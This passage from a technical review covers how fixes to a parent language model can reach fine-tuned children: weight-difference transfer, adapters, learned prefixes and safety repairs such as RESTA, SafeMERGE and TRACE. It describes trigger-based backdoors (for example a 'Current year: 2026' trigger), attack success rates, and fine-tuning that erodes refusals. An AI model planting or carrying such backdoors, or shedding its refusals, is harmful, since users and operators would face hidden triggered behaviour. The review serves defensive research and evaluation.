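A customer who uses the parent unchanged can download the patched version and retrain the classifier. A developer who has fine-tuned the parent cannot do this without losing the fine-tuning, because it would replace the child's weights, $P + D$, with those of the patched parent, $P + F$. Liu and colleagues did not test whether $F$ also works when added to a child's weights. The provider calculates $F$ to preserve the parent's behaviour, and none of the three losses protects what the child learned in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may also have weakened or altered the backdoor.

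The child's owner could instead run Mudjacking on the child itself. Gao and colleagues did something close to this with language models that generate text. They fine-tuned the models on partly poisoned data, so that each one refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger such as "Current year: 2026". They then applied Mudjacking as one of ten existing methods to compare with their own. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to judge sentiment, with five ways of planting the backdoor:

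| Backdoor | Before repair | After Mudjacking | After Mudjacking with the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Composite (several triggers) | 97 | 32 | 32 |
| Universal jailbreak | 96 | 34 | 28 |
| Sleeper | 99 | 66 | 24 |
| Polished | 97 | 97 | 29 |

The paper's own method, Patcher, needed only 300 clean examples and left at most 1 per cent of attacks succeeding in every case. On a model from the Qwen family, Mudjacking did worse still, leaving between 30 and 97 per cent succeeding. Knowing the exact trigger helped a great deal against two of the five backdoors, but between 10 and 32 per cent of attacks still succeeded. A better estimate of the trigger would therefore not have been enough here, although it would have been for the faint whole-image trigger.

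The backdoors in this experiment entered during the child's own fine-tuning, so they were not inherited flaws. Gao and colleagues also had to adapt Mudjacking to models that write text instead of supplying vectors to a classifier. They describe their version as making triggered inputs less similar to the attacker's target class, whereas the original makes a misclassified input more similar to a correctly classified one. The poor results could come from the altered weights, the different kind of model or the adaptation. Running the original method on fine-tuned image models would help separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have done so.

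## Experiments on carrying a parent's fix over by adding weight differences

The developer of a fine-tuned child $C$ may be able to keep its training and still receive the parent's patch $F$. Subtracting the old parent $P$ from the child leaves the child's own training, $C - P$, which the developer can add to the patched parent:

$$(P + F) + (C - P) = C + F.$$

Moving the child's training to the patched parent (the left side) gives the same weights as adding the parent's patch to the child (the right side). Researchers have tried moving fine-tuning from one version of a parent to the next, mainly to avoid retraining, so their results are also evidence about patches.

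### What the sum requires

The old parent, the patched parent and the derived model need the same architecture, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Corresponding weights must also have the same function. They normally do if the publisher made the patch by training the old parent further, because fine-tuning keeps the hidden units in the same order.

Whoever does the sum needs the old parent, the patched parent and the child, but not the child's training data. In the Heron example, the company has both versions of Heron and can download Clinic, so it could produce a patched Clinic without seeing any clinical data. It would have to subtract the right version of Heron. If it subtracted some other version $P_0$, the result would be

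$$(P + F) + (C - P_0) = C + F + (P - P_0),$$

and the unwanted difference between the two versions would end up in Clinic.

The flaw may survive even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose a model has a single weight and the flaw appears whenever this weight is above 1. The publisher patches the parent by subtracting 1.1 from the weight, and the owners of two child models do the same.

| Model | Weight before | Weight after | Flaw after |
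|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2.0 | 0.9 | No |
| First child | 1.8 | 0.7 | No |
| Second child | 2.5 | 1.4 | Yes |

The second child's training had moved the weight further from the safe range, so a patch just large enough for the parent was too small for that child. Subtracting 1.6 would fix all three, but it would lower the first child's weight to 0.2, and that child may need a higher value to do its own task well. In a real model, a flaw depends on many weights together and nobody knows where the threshold is, so the owner has to test the child after adding the patch.

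### Moving fine-tuning between versions of Llama

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this addition on the 8-billion-weight models of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. Meta released each version as a plain model and as an Instruct model fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each version, the researchers subtracted the plain model's weights from the Instruct model's and added the difference to the plain model of the other version, without further training. The table gives the scores in per cent.

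| Test | 3.0 Instruct | Plain 3.1 + 3.0's fine-tuning | 3.1 Instruct | Plain 3.0 + 3.1's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.1 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 82.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 28.8 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 44.7 |
| School science (ARC) | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 31.5 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 25.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 70.0 |
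| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.6 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |

By the identity above, plain 3.1 with 3.0's fine-tuning is the same model as 3.0 Instruct with the parent's update added. The update did this child almost no harm. Its score fell by 1.3 points on GSM8K and rose on the other five tests. But the scores are little evidence of whether the child received whatever Meta had improved in the parent, because the two plain models scored within 2 points of each other on every test.

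A second experiment is closer to an independent developer's situation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, using roughly 15,000 examples for each language, and added the resulting weight differences to Llama 3.1 Instruct. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions in each language, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Language | Old parent | Old child | New parent | New parent + child's difference |
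|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

The Turkish child kept exactly the same score, and the Malagasy child gained slightly. The researchers say the transfer brought no benefit for Sinhala, since the new parent was already better than the old child. But Sinhala is the most informative of the three for patching, because it shows that adding weight differences can carry a parent's improvement over to a child. The parent had improved by 9.7 points between versions, and the child improved by 3.3 points when it received the same update.

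### How far apart the two parents can be

To find out when the sum works, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OLMo 2 7B as if they were successive releases. The first three came from general training on web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The other two came from a second stage with better and more technical data, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples and added the resulting differences to the other checkpoints. These are some of the GSM8K scores, in per cent:

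| Difference added | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From checkpoint 1 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From checkpoint 3 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From checkpoint 4 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From checkpoint 5 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| None, but fine-tuned directly | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

The last checkpoint did slightly better when the researchers added the weight difference from a nearby checkpoint than when they fine-tuned it directly. It lost most of its existing ability when they added the difference from the first checkpoint instead.

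The number of training steps between two parents doesn't reliably predict whether adding the weight difference will work. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are 6,000 steps apart, yet the difference from checkpoint 4 slightly lowered checkpoint 3's score. The difference from checkpoint 2, which is 329,000 steps away, raised it by about 15 points. The change in data between the two stages probably mattered more than the amount of training.

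Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by linear connectivity. Two models $A$ and $B$ are linearly connected if every model on the straight line between them,

$$(1 - a)A + aB, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1,$$

performs about as well as the models at the two ends. If performance collapses partway along the line, the models have arrived at separate solutions, and a change that helps one may damage the other. A publisher can check a patch for this by testing the parent with a quarter, a half and three quarters of $F$ added.

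Connectivity cannot fully explain the results. The line between checkpoints 3 and 4 is the same in both directions, but adding checkpoint 3's difference to checkpoint 4 helped, while the reverse did not. The researchers also argue that stronger models benefit more from a transferred difference. Their experiment cannot separate these two explanations well, because the two strongest checkpoints were also the closest together.

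A security patch would usually change the parent much less than a new stage of training does, so the patched parent should be close to the old one, which is the favourable case in these results.

### Aligning two separately trained parents

A publisher might instead fix a flaw by training a replacement from scratch, for example on data without the poisoned examples. The new parent's hidden units would be in a different order, so simply adding the child's weight changes would apply them to the wrong units.

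In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) align the units before adding the difference. Their method, TransFusion, builds on an earlier technique called re-basin, after the "basin" of weights around a good solution. It works as follows:

1. In ordinary layers, find the order of the old parent's units that makes its weights most similar to the new parent's.
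2. In attention layers, pair the attention heads of the two parents. The method compares their singular values, which are numbers that summarise a matrix and stay the same when its rows or columns change places.
3. Within each pair of heads, reorder the individual units.
4. Apply the same reordering, written $\pi$, to the child's difference $D$, and add the result to the new parent $P_2$:

$$P_2 + \alpha\,\pi(D),$$

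where $\alpha$ is a scaling number. The method uses no training data, and a single reordering serves for all the children of the same parent.

The researchers tested the method on two versions of the image model CLIP with the same architecture, trained separately on different data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with $\alpha$ set to 1.

| Task | New parent alone | Plain addition | Addition after alignment |
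|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 49.0 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43.4 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 |

Alignment turned the losses into gains, but the gains are small compared with the children's earlier accuracy. On their old parent, they had scored 75 per cent on textures and well above 95 per cent on the other three tasks, so most of the effect of their training was lost in the transfer. When the researchers used ten labelled images per class to set a separate scale for each layer, accuracy on house numbers rose to about 56 per cent, still far below the old child's.

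A publisher who wants existing children to benefit from a fix therefore has good reason to patch the released parent rather than replace it with a separately trained model. A replacement may give new users a better parent, but on this evidence the owners of existing children would have to retrain them.

### Old adapters on a changed parent

When a user loads an old adapter on a patched parent, the software automatically computes the sum $(P + F) + sBA$. The question is how well the adapter still does its task.

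In *Heirloom*, a study of language models that run on phones, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) copied personal adapters from Qwen3-4B to a further-trained version with the same architecture. Each of the 19 users had an adapter that had learned to label films with one of 15 tags as that user would. After the move, average accuracy fell from 58.9 to 51.6 per cent, and results were worse for 18 of the 19 users. The copied adapters also mislabelled 23 per cent of the films they had previously labelled correctly.

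A film-tagging adapter made for the new parent but not personalised to the user scored 44.5 per cent, so the copied adapters kept about half the benefit of personalisation. The Qwen update changed both the weights and how the model encodes word positions, so a narrow patch would probably do less damage.

In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in turn, and tested an old adapter on the model after each round. The adapter always did worse than on the original parent but better than no adapter. Of the four updated parents, it did best on the last, which had received the most further training. As with the OLMo checkpoints, the kind of change seems to matter more than the amount.

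If the new parent has a different architecture, the old adapter's matrices may not fit. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to convert adapters between different language models without data or training, and *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) does the same for image generators. Chen and colleagues had poor results with another conversion method, LoRASuite, when they moved adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. On film tagging, Phi-4-mini scored 8.9 per cent with a converted adapter and 26.3 per cent with no adapter. They had to write their own version of LoRASuite because its published code did not support these models.

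### Tests on security and safety flaws

The experiments described so far measured what the models could do, but none checked whether a flaw had been removed. No published experiment seems to have patched a flawed parent and added the resulting weight difference to children that had inherited the flaw, though a few studies come close.

In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) removed backdoors from CLIP image models by subtracting a weight difference. They started with a backdoored model $B$ and trained it further on 2,000 images that contained the trigger and carried the attacker's chosen label. This gave a second model, $B^{+}$, in which the backdoor was stronger. The difference between the two is an estimate of how the backdoor changes the weights, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of it from the original:

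$$B - \alpha\,(B^{+} - B).$$

The experiments used three datasets and three kinds of trigger. The fix lowered the attack success rate from between 91 and 100 per cent to at most 2 per cent, and the models kept about 95 to 99 per cent of their accuracy on clean images.

Abdelraheem and colleagues then took the difference from a model trained on ImageNet and subtracted it from models trained on two other datasets with the same trigger. They report that the subtraction remained effective, although in one model the trigger led to a different wrong answer. A weight difference made on one model can therefore remove a backdoor from another. But these models were siblings, and the researchers had planted the backdoor in each separately. An inherited backdoor might be easier to remove, because the child starts with an exact copy of the parent's, or harder if fine-tuning has altered it.

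Other studies add one patch to many children of the same parent, as a publisher would, but the flaw they repair is one that the children acquired themselves, the loss of refusals during fine-tuning. An earlier method called RESTA makes an unsafe copy $U$ of the parent by training it on harmful answers, then adds the opposite change to the child:

$$C + \lambda\,(P - U),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the patch.

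In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested RESTA on three children of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each fine-tuned on a different set of harmful examples. RESTA raised the share of safe answers from 18 to 99 per cent for the child trained on 100 examples. For the child trained on 500, the share rose only from 10 to 15 per cent, and for the child trained on 1,000 it fell from 11 to 8 per cent. On three similar children of Qwen3.5-9B, RESTA left the share at 10 per cent or less.

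The Llama results resemble the one-weight example, in which one patch was enough for one child but too small for another. The number of examples may not fully explain this, since the three datasets also differed in content. As the researchers made the patch stronger, the share of safe answers from the child trained on 500 examples rose from 10.5 to 74.4 per cent, but the score of a harmless child trained to summarise conversations fell from 50.4 to 6.3 per cent.

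Li and colleagues therefore designed a patch to work on a range of children. They alternate between two steps. First they train a copy of the parent a little further on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, as a customer might. Then they freeze that copy and adjust the patch so that the copy with the patch added refuses harmful requests and still does ordinary tasks. Over many rounds, the patch is trained on copies with damage ranging from slight to severe.

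The finished patch is a small adapter that works on fully fine-tuned children without adjustment. With it, all six children trained only on harmful data gave 100 per cent safe answers, and six trained on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data gave at least 94 per cent. Scores on the children's own tasks changed by at most 1.7 points. A publisher could try the same approach against a backdoor by fine-tuning the flawed parent on several tasks and training $F$ to work on all the resulting models, though nobody seems to have done this yet.

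Li and colleagues made all these children themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested patches on models that other people had published. Their patch uses a direction $v$ in the parent's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. They calculate it from the Instruct parent and strengthen it in each chosen weight matrix $W$:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top} W).$$

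They compared this with RESTA on seven public fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 1B and on Meta's own plain model, which they counted as an eighth. The scores below range from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Models | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| The eight models, unpatched | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
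| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| With Han and Takahashi's patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |

Both patches brought the models' average score for refusing harmful requests above that of the Instruct model. But with Han and Takahashi's patch, the overall scores of three of the eight models fell by 1.1 to 2.0 points.

The smaller changes may also be unreliable. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of them. In some comparisons, relying on one judge instead of the majority turned a gain in safety into a loss.

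*EnchTable* (2025) and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) propose further patches for safety lost in fine-tuning, and developers can also merge a child with a safety-trained model. All of these methods repair damage from the child's own training. They show that one patch can work on many children, but a flaw inherited from the parent may respond differently.

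### Retraining the child on the patched parent

Instead of adding differences, the owner can repeat the child's fine-tuning on the patched parent, using the original data. The training then adjusts to the new weights, so the old difference no longer has to fit them. In the Qwen update where copied adapters lost 7.2 points, Chen and colleagues found that retrained adapters lost only 0.5. The retrained adapters still mislabelled 17 per cent of the films that the old adapters had labelled correctly, so an owner should expect individual answers to change even when the average barely changes.

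Retraining many derived models can take a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues assume that retraining one adapter takes about 4 hours on an A100 GPU, so a service with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 GPU-hours. Some owners have to retrain anyway, because the service that hosts the parent retires old versions.

Starting from the old adapter can shorten training. Xu and colleagues propose starting from a weighted mixture of the old adapter and the parent's own change, with weights chosen by trial on a small sample of the task. The adapter is then trained, at first staying close to that starting point. On one language task, this took about 8 hours to reach 91 per cent accuracy, compared with about 71 hours from scratch. Starting from the unmodified old adapter took about four times as long as starting from the mixture, but less than half as long as training from scratch. Both starting points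 gave final accuracy at least as good as training from scratch. After a security patch, an owner who used the mixture would have to check that the flaw had not come back, since the weights are chosen for task performance alone.

Lin and colleagues likewise found that a transferred difference can be a useful starting point for fine-tuning even when it works badly by itself. With the difference from the first OLMo checkpoint added, the last checkpoint scored only 19.6 per cent. After further fine-tuning it scored 78.6 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent for fine-tuning alone. Some of that advantage may come from extra training, because the transferred difference came from training on the same maths examples.

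Rinaldi and colleagues point out that privacy rules or storage limits can make the data unavailable to the owner. If the owner still has the inputs but not the correct answers, a new adapter can be trained on the old child's answers instead. Chen and colleagues did this on the Qwen update and lost only 0.8 points. This is riskier after a security flaw, because the answers come from the flawed model. A backdoor would probably not appear in the answers unless some of the inputs contained the trigger, but a fault that affects ordinary answers could pass to the new adapter.

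Retraining doesn't guarantee that the flaw won't return either. In the one-weight example, the second child's task might work best with a weight of about 2.5. Fine-tuning would then raise the weight from the patched value of 0.9, and the flaw could return once the weight passed 1. The retrained child therefore needs the same test for the flaw as one patched by addition.

Adding the weight difference takes almost no compute, so an owner with access to the weights can reasonably try it first, then test whether the flaw is gone and how well the child still does its own task. If the flaw is gone but the child does worse at its task, some further fine-tuning may be enough. If the flaw remains, the owner can retrain the child from the patched parent or, if the data for that isn't available, try to remove the flaw from the child directly.

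## Experiments on repairing the derived model directly

An owner who cannot rebuild a derived model on the patched parent can try to repair the existing model directly. Researchers have tested two methods, one that adds a learned prefix to every input and leaves the weights unchanged, and one that changes the weights. Most of the weight repairs aim to restore a derived model's refusals of harmful requests after fine-tuning has removed them, rather than to fix a flaw inherited from the parent.

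### A learned prefix

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) describe a patch that the operator attaches to the input. A language model converts each token of text into a vector before processing it. The patch consists of 50 extra vectors, called virtual tokens, which the software places before the user's. Training can adjust them freely because they need not match any real words. In Llama 2 7B each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800, equivalent to about 0.003 per cent of the number of weights in the model. The patch file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the whole model.

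Training the prefix requires answers from a safer teacher model, but not access to its weights. The flawed model's weights stay fixed. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the teacher answers a set of prompts, and the researchers adjust the prefix to make the flawed model more likely to produce the same answers, token by token.

The second stage, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt: a safe one from the teacher, $y_s$, and an unsafe one from the flawed model, $y_u$. The researchers keep a pair only if the teacher's answer is acceptable in itself and clearly safer than the other. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer without the prefix and $q$ the probability with it, training increases

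$$\log\frac{q(y_s)}{p(y_s)} - \log\frac{q(y_u)}{p(y_u)}.$$

The prefix therefore learns to favour the safe answer over the unsafe one more than the model did before. Used alone, the first stage barely changed toxicity, and the second reduced it but made the text much less fluent.

Arif and colleagues measured toxicity with prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, sampling 25 continuations of each. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity is higher when a reference language model assigns the text a lower probability, which usually means the text is less fluent.

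| Model | Toxic rate before (%) | With prefix (%) | Teacher (%) | Perplexity, before → with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2 | 12.5 | 46.7 | 8.7 → 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3 | 45.8 | 35.8 | 8.0 → 14.4 |
| Aya-23 8B | 96.7 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 9.1 → 12.6 |

A written instruction to generate safe responses lowered Llama 2's toxic rate only to 83.1 per cent. Two of the patched models did better than their teachers, probably because the second stage used the least toxic of the teacher's 25 answers to each prompt. The result for the patched Llama 2 may be optimistic, because in another experiment in the same paper, also with 25 continuations per prompt, the model still had a toxic rate of 43 per cent with a toxicity prefix.

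The prefix lowered the two Llama models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by less than 1 percentage point. Aya-23's score fell from 49.4 to 44.0 per cent, and its score on the computer security questions fell from 66 to 52 per cent.

A second set of prefixes targeted gender bias. Llama 2 7B used gendered words in 29 per cent of its sentences about people at work without the prefix, and in 1 per cent with it. For Vicuna 13B the share fell from 33 per cent to zero, but the model's underlying bias between male and female words hardly changed (from 0.45 to 0.43, where zero means no bias). The published samples also seem to show answers becoming more generic. With its prefix, Vicuna 7B described a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting in almost the same words, as sociable and eager to learn. Perplexity rose only slightly, because generic answers can still be fluent.

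To test refusals, the researchers first fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions, which left them complying with 68 to 70 per cent of harmful requests. With a prefix, none of the three complied with any, and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals) also stopped working. Perplexity rose from about 2.3 to about 9, though some of the increase may reflect the difference between a refusal and a long, helpful answer. The patched models and their teachers have identical perplexities to four decimal places, which is odd, since the published sample answers differ slightly. Arif and colleagues don't report how often the patched models refuse harmless requests.

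A publisher that finds several flaws over time would want to combine prefixes, but this worked badly. Averaging a toxicity prefix and a bias prefix left a toxic rate of 100 per cent. Training the toxicity prefix further on bias, with some of the old toxicity examples mixed in, raised the toxic rate from 43 to 58 per cent. Adding refusals as a third goal raised it to 85 per cent. On this evidence, each new flaw requires retesting all the earlier fixes.

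### Using the parent's prefix on its children

A prefix made for a parent will load on any child whose input vectors have the same length, but it may not work there. Arif and colleagues trained a separate prefix on each model they patched, although they showed that the teacher can come from another family. A prefix for Llama 2 left a toxic rate of 8.3 per cent when trained on Aya-23's answers, compared with 18.3 per cent when the teacher was a safer Llama 2.

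They also had bias prefixes for both Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, a chat model that other developers had fine-tuned from a Llama model, but they don't report trying either model's prefix on the other. No one appears to have published a test of a parent's prefix on its fine-tuned children, so sending one prefix to a whole family of models remains unproven.

An operator can also remove the prefix or never install it. Arif and colleagues present this as an advantage, since operators can quickly undo a patch that causes trouble. The prefix suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and gives customers only the answers. If the hospital supplier in the Heron example published a prefix alongside Clinic, people could still download Clinic's weights and run them without it. A developer who fine-tuned or quantized those weights would also start from the unrepaired model.

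A patch added to the weights is harder to leave out by accident, but anyone who has both the patched weights and the patch can remove it by subtraction. Li and colleagues, whose method TRACE trains a weight patch for many derived models, assume that the provider hosts the models and keeps the weights and the patch private.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) examined the damage that weight repairs have to undo. They fine-tuned four chat models with adapters on up to five kinds of harmless data, then measured the average refusal rate across seven collections of harmful requests. Of the 16 derived models, 15 refused less often than their parents.

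The drop in refusal rate varied widely. Mathematics data lowered the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while a broad collection of instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Programming data cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate from 78.1 to 13.6 per cent but left Qwen3 4B's almost unchanged. Knowing the kind of fine-tuning data is therefore a poor substitute for testing the derived model. One test may not be enough either, since one model fine-tuned on medical data refused 79.5 per cent of the requests in one collection and 22.1 per cent in another.

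Han and Takahashi collected seven fine-tunes of Llama 3.2 1B from public registries. Six scored between 1 and 14 points lower on safety than Meta's Instruct model, and the seventh scored 6 points higher. Some of the developers had weakened refusals on purpose.

### Merging only the layers that have drifted

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) finds and repairs only the layers where fine-tuning has moved away from the parent's safety training. The method is for children made with adapters and needs a second adapter, which the owner trains on the same parent with safe answers to harmful prompts. Because this safety adapter does not depend on the child's task, the owner can make it once and reuse it.

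For each layer, the method first estimates what safety training changed, by subtracting the weights of the plain parent from those of the chat version:

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{plain}}.$$

If $D$ is the change that the child's adapter makes in the same layer, the method projects $D$ onto the directions in $V$ and compares the result with the original $D$:

$$\rho = \cos\!\left(D,\; \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert}\,D\right).$$

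Here $\lVert V\rVert$ is the overall size of $V$. A low $\rho$ means that much of the child's change lies outside the directions that safety training used, and the method treats such a layer as unsafe. Where $\rho$ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces $D$ with a mixture,

$$aD + (1-a)S,$$

where $S$ is the safety adapter's change in that layer. In one experiment with Qwen2, the threshold was 0.65 and $a$ was 0.7, so the repaired layers kept 70 per cent of the child's change.

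The table gives the share of harmful answers on one set of harmful requests, and the accuracy on the child's own task.

| Parent and task | Harmful answers: parent → child → repaired (%) | Task accuracy: parent → child → repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, maths | 5.0 → 27.8 → 7.5 | 22.7 → 27.4 → 27.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 5.0 → 12.5 → 8.1 | 55.2 → 72.6 → 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 11.3 → 28.3 → 8.8 | 73.8 → 78.2 → 78.5 |
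| Qwen2 7B, medicine | 18.2 → 26.0 → 8.5 | 73.6 → 79.6 → 80.3 |

The derived models kept nearly all of what they had learned, and two of the four ended up safer than their parents. Changing only selected layers seems to help preserve accuracy. The medical model derived from Llama 2 gave fewer harmful answers (5.8 per cent) after RESTA, which changes every layer, but its accuracy dropped to 57.1 per cent, close to that of a parent with no medical training. The method of selecting layers also affected accuracy. When Djuhera and colleagues chose them by how far the weights had moved instead of by direction, maths accuracy for Llama 3.1 fell to 42.1 per cent, possibly because a large change can simply reflect the model learning its task.

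All the children in these experiments came from harmless fine-tuning, and the researchers asked the harmful questions directly, without jailbreaks.

### Training one patch for many children

SafeMERGE examines every child separately, whereas TRACE adds the same patch to every child of a parent. Li and colleagues train that patch on a copy of the parent that they damage a little more at each step. The patch is trained to restore refusals while preserving performance on ordinary tasks.

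Li and colleagues also showed which parts of this procedure matter by training patches with some parts left out. They tested these patches on a child model fine-tuned on harmful data.

| How they trained the patch | Safe answers (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.6 | 68.3 |
| On the undamaged parent only | 16.0 | 65.9 |
| On the most damaged copy only | 9.0 | 66.4 |
| On all copies, without ordinary tasks in the patch's training | 5.1 | 24.7 |
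| Full procedure | 100.0 | 68.0 |

A patch trained on the parent alone barely helped the child model. This is the closest available evidence on whether a parent's prefix would work on its children, and it is discouraging, although a prefix is a different kind of patch and these children were unusually badly damaged. A publisher who wants one prefix for a whole family would do well to train it on a range of fine-tuned copies.

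The complete patch also remained effective when users had trained their models for longer. After 30 passes through the harmful data, patched children still gave safe answers at least 98.7 per cent of the time, and their accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 1.6 points of that of unpatched children. Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes on a machine with eight GPUs, and adding it to a child took 0.41 seconds.

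The size of the measured improvement depends on how the answers are judged. An automatic safety classifier rated at most 10 per cent of the answers from one type of unpatched child as safe. With a different scoring method and a general language model as judge, the refusal rate for that type of child was 58 per cent before the patch and 96 per cent after it. The gain was clear under both methods but much smaller under the second. Li and colleagues trained the patch with a single fixed refusal sentence and tested it mainly on requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. They leave borderline requests, where a model may refuse too much or too little, to future work.

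Other researchers have had some success with corrections taken from the parent. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) examined one part of Llama 3 8B where the model's activity separates safe answers from unsafe ones, and found that fine-tuning hardly changed this separation. The researchers could therefore calculate a correction from the parent and apply it to the parent's children without recalibrating it. The correction acts on the model's internal activity while the model runs, so the operator has to keep it switched on, as with a prefix.

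A compromise is to make one patch and adjust its strength for each child. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) train a safety adapter once per parent, then use a few examples to set one number per layer for each child. Across five parents and four tasks, this lowered the share of harmful answers by an average of 11.5 percentage points, more than the 7.7 points that fine-tuning had added. For the children of Llama 3 8B, the reduction was only 3 to 8 points, and they still gave harmful answers to 28 to 48 per cent of requests. The parent itself had given harmful answers to 33 to 41 per cent, so there was not much safety to restore.

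### Comparing repairs under one protocol

Each of these studies tested its own method on its own children, so their results are hard to compare. Seth and colleagues built a software library, SafeTune, that runs many repairs on the same children and scores them with the same tests. They compared three approaches:

- Adding a safety weight difference to the finished child takes seconds.
- Repeating the fine-tuning with a safeguard against losing refusals takes hours and needs the child's training data.
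- Unlearning, which trains the finished child to avoid harmful answers, also takes hours and needs examples of the answers to avoid.

The table gives the average refusal rate for harmful requests, in per cent. The parent models' rates were 80.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 78.1 for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Child | Unrepaired | Weight difference | Repeated fine-tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
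| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

The quick repair was enough where the damage was slight, but the slower ones did better where it was severe. These scores cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100. One method not listed in the table reduced a child's score on school mathematics to zero. An owner therefore needs to check how the child handles its own task and harmless requests before choosing the method with the highest score.

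SafeMERGE did less well in tests by Seth and colleagues than in those by its developers. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. SafeMERGE raised the rate to 72.0 per cent, recovering about half the loss, and increased medical exam accuracy from 50.6 to 53.1 per cent. RESTA raised the refusal rate to only 60.0 per cent and lowered exam accuracy to 46.5. Adding a weight difference at a fifth of full strength matched SafeMERGE's refusal rate, with exam accuracy of 50.0 per cent. At full strength, the same weight difference reduced refusals to 13.5 per cent and exam accuracy to 20.7, so applying it without testing would have made the derived model worse on both measures.

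Seth and colleagues didn't include TRACE in these comparisons, and Li and colleagues didn't test SafeMERGE, so it is unclear which method works better on the same derived model.

### Lost safety and inherited flaws

Repairs of this kind assume that the parent behaved well and that fine-tuning damaged that behaviour. SafeMERGE looks for layers that have departed from the parent's safety training, and the weight differences in Seth and colleagues' comparison come from a safety-trained version of the parent. If the flaw is inherited, the parent has it too, so moving the derived model back towards the parent cannot help.

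SafeMERGE edits only the adapter and leaves the parent's weights unchanged, so if Heron's backdoor is in those weights, it will still be there after the merge. Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour can carry over from the original models and that their method does not filter it out. Han and Takahashi likewise distinguish their patch, which is meant to restore lost safety, from methods designed to remove backdoors. TRACE would probably miss Heron's backdoor too, because it teaches the child model to refuse harmful requests, and a request for ordinary code is not harmful.

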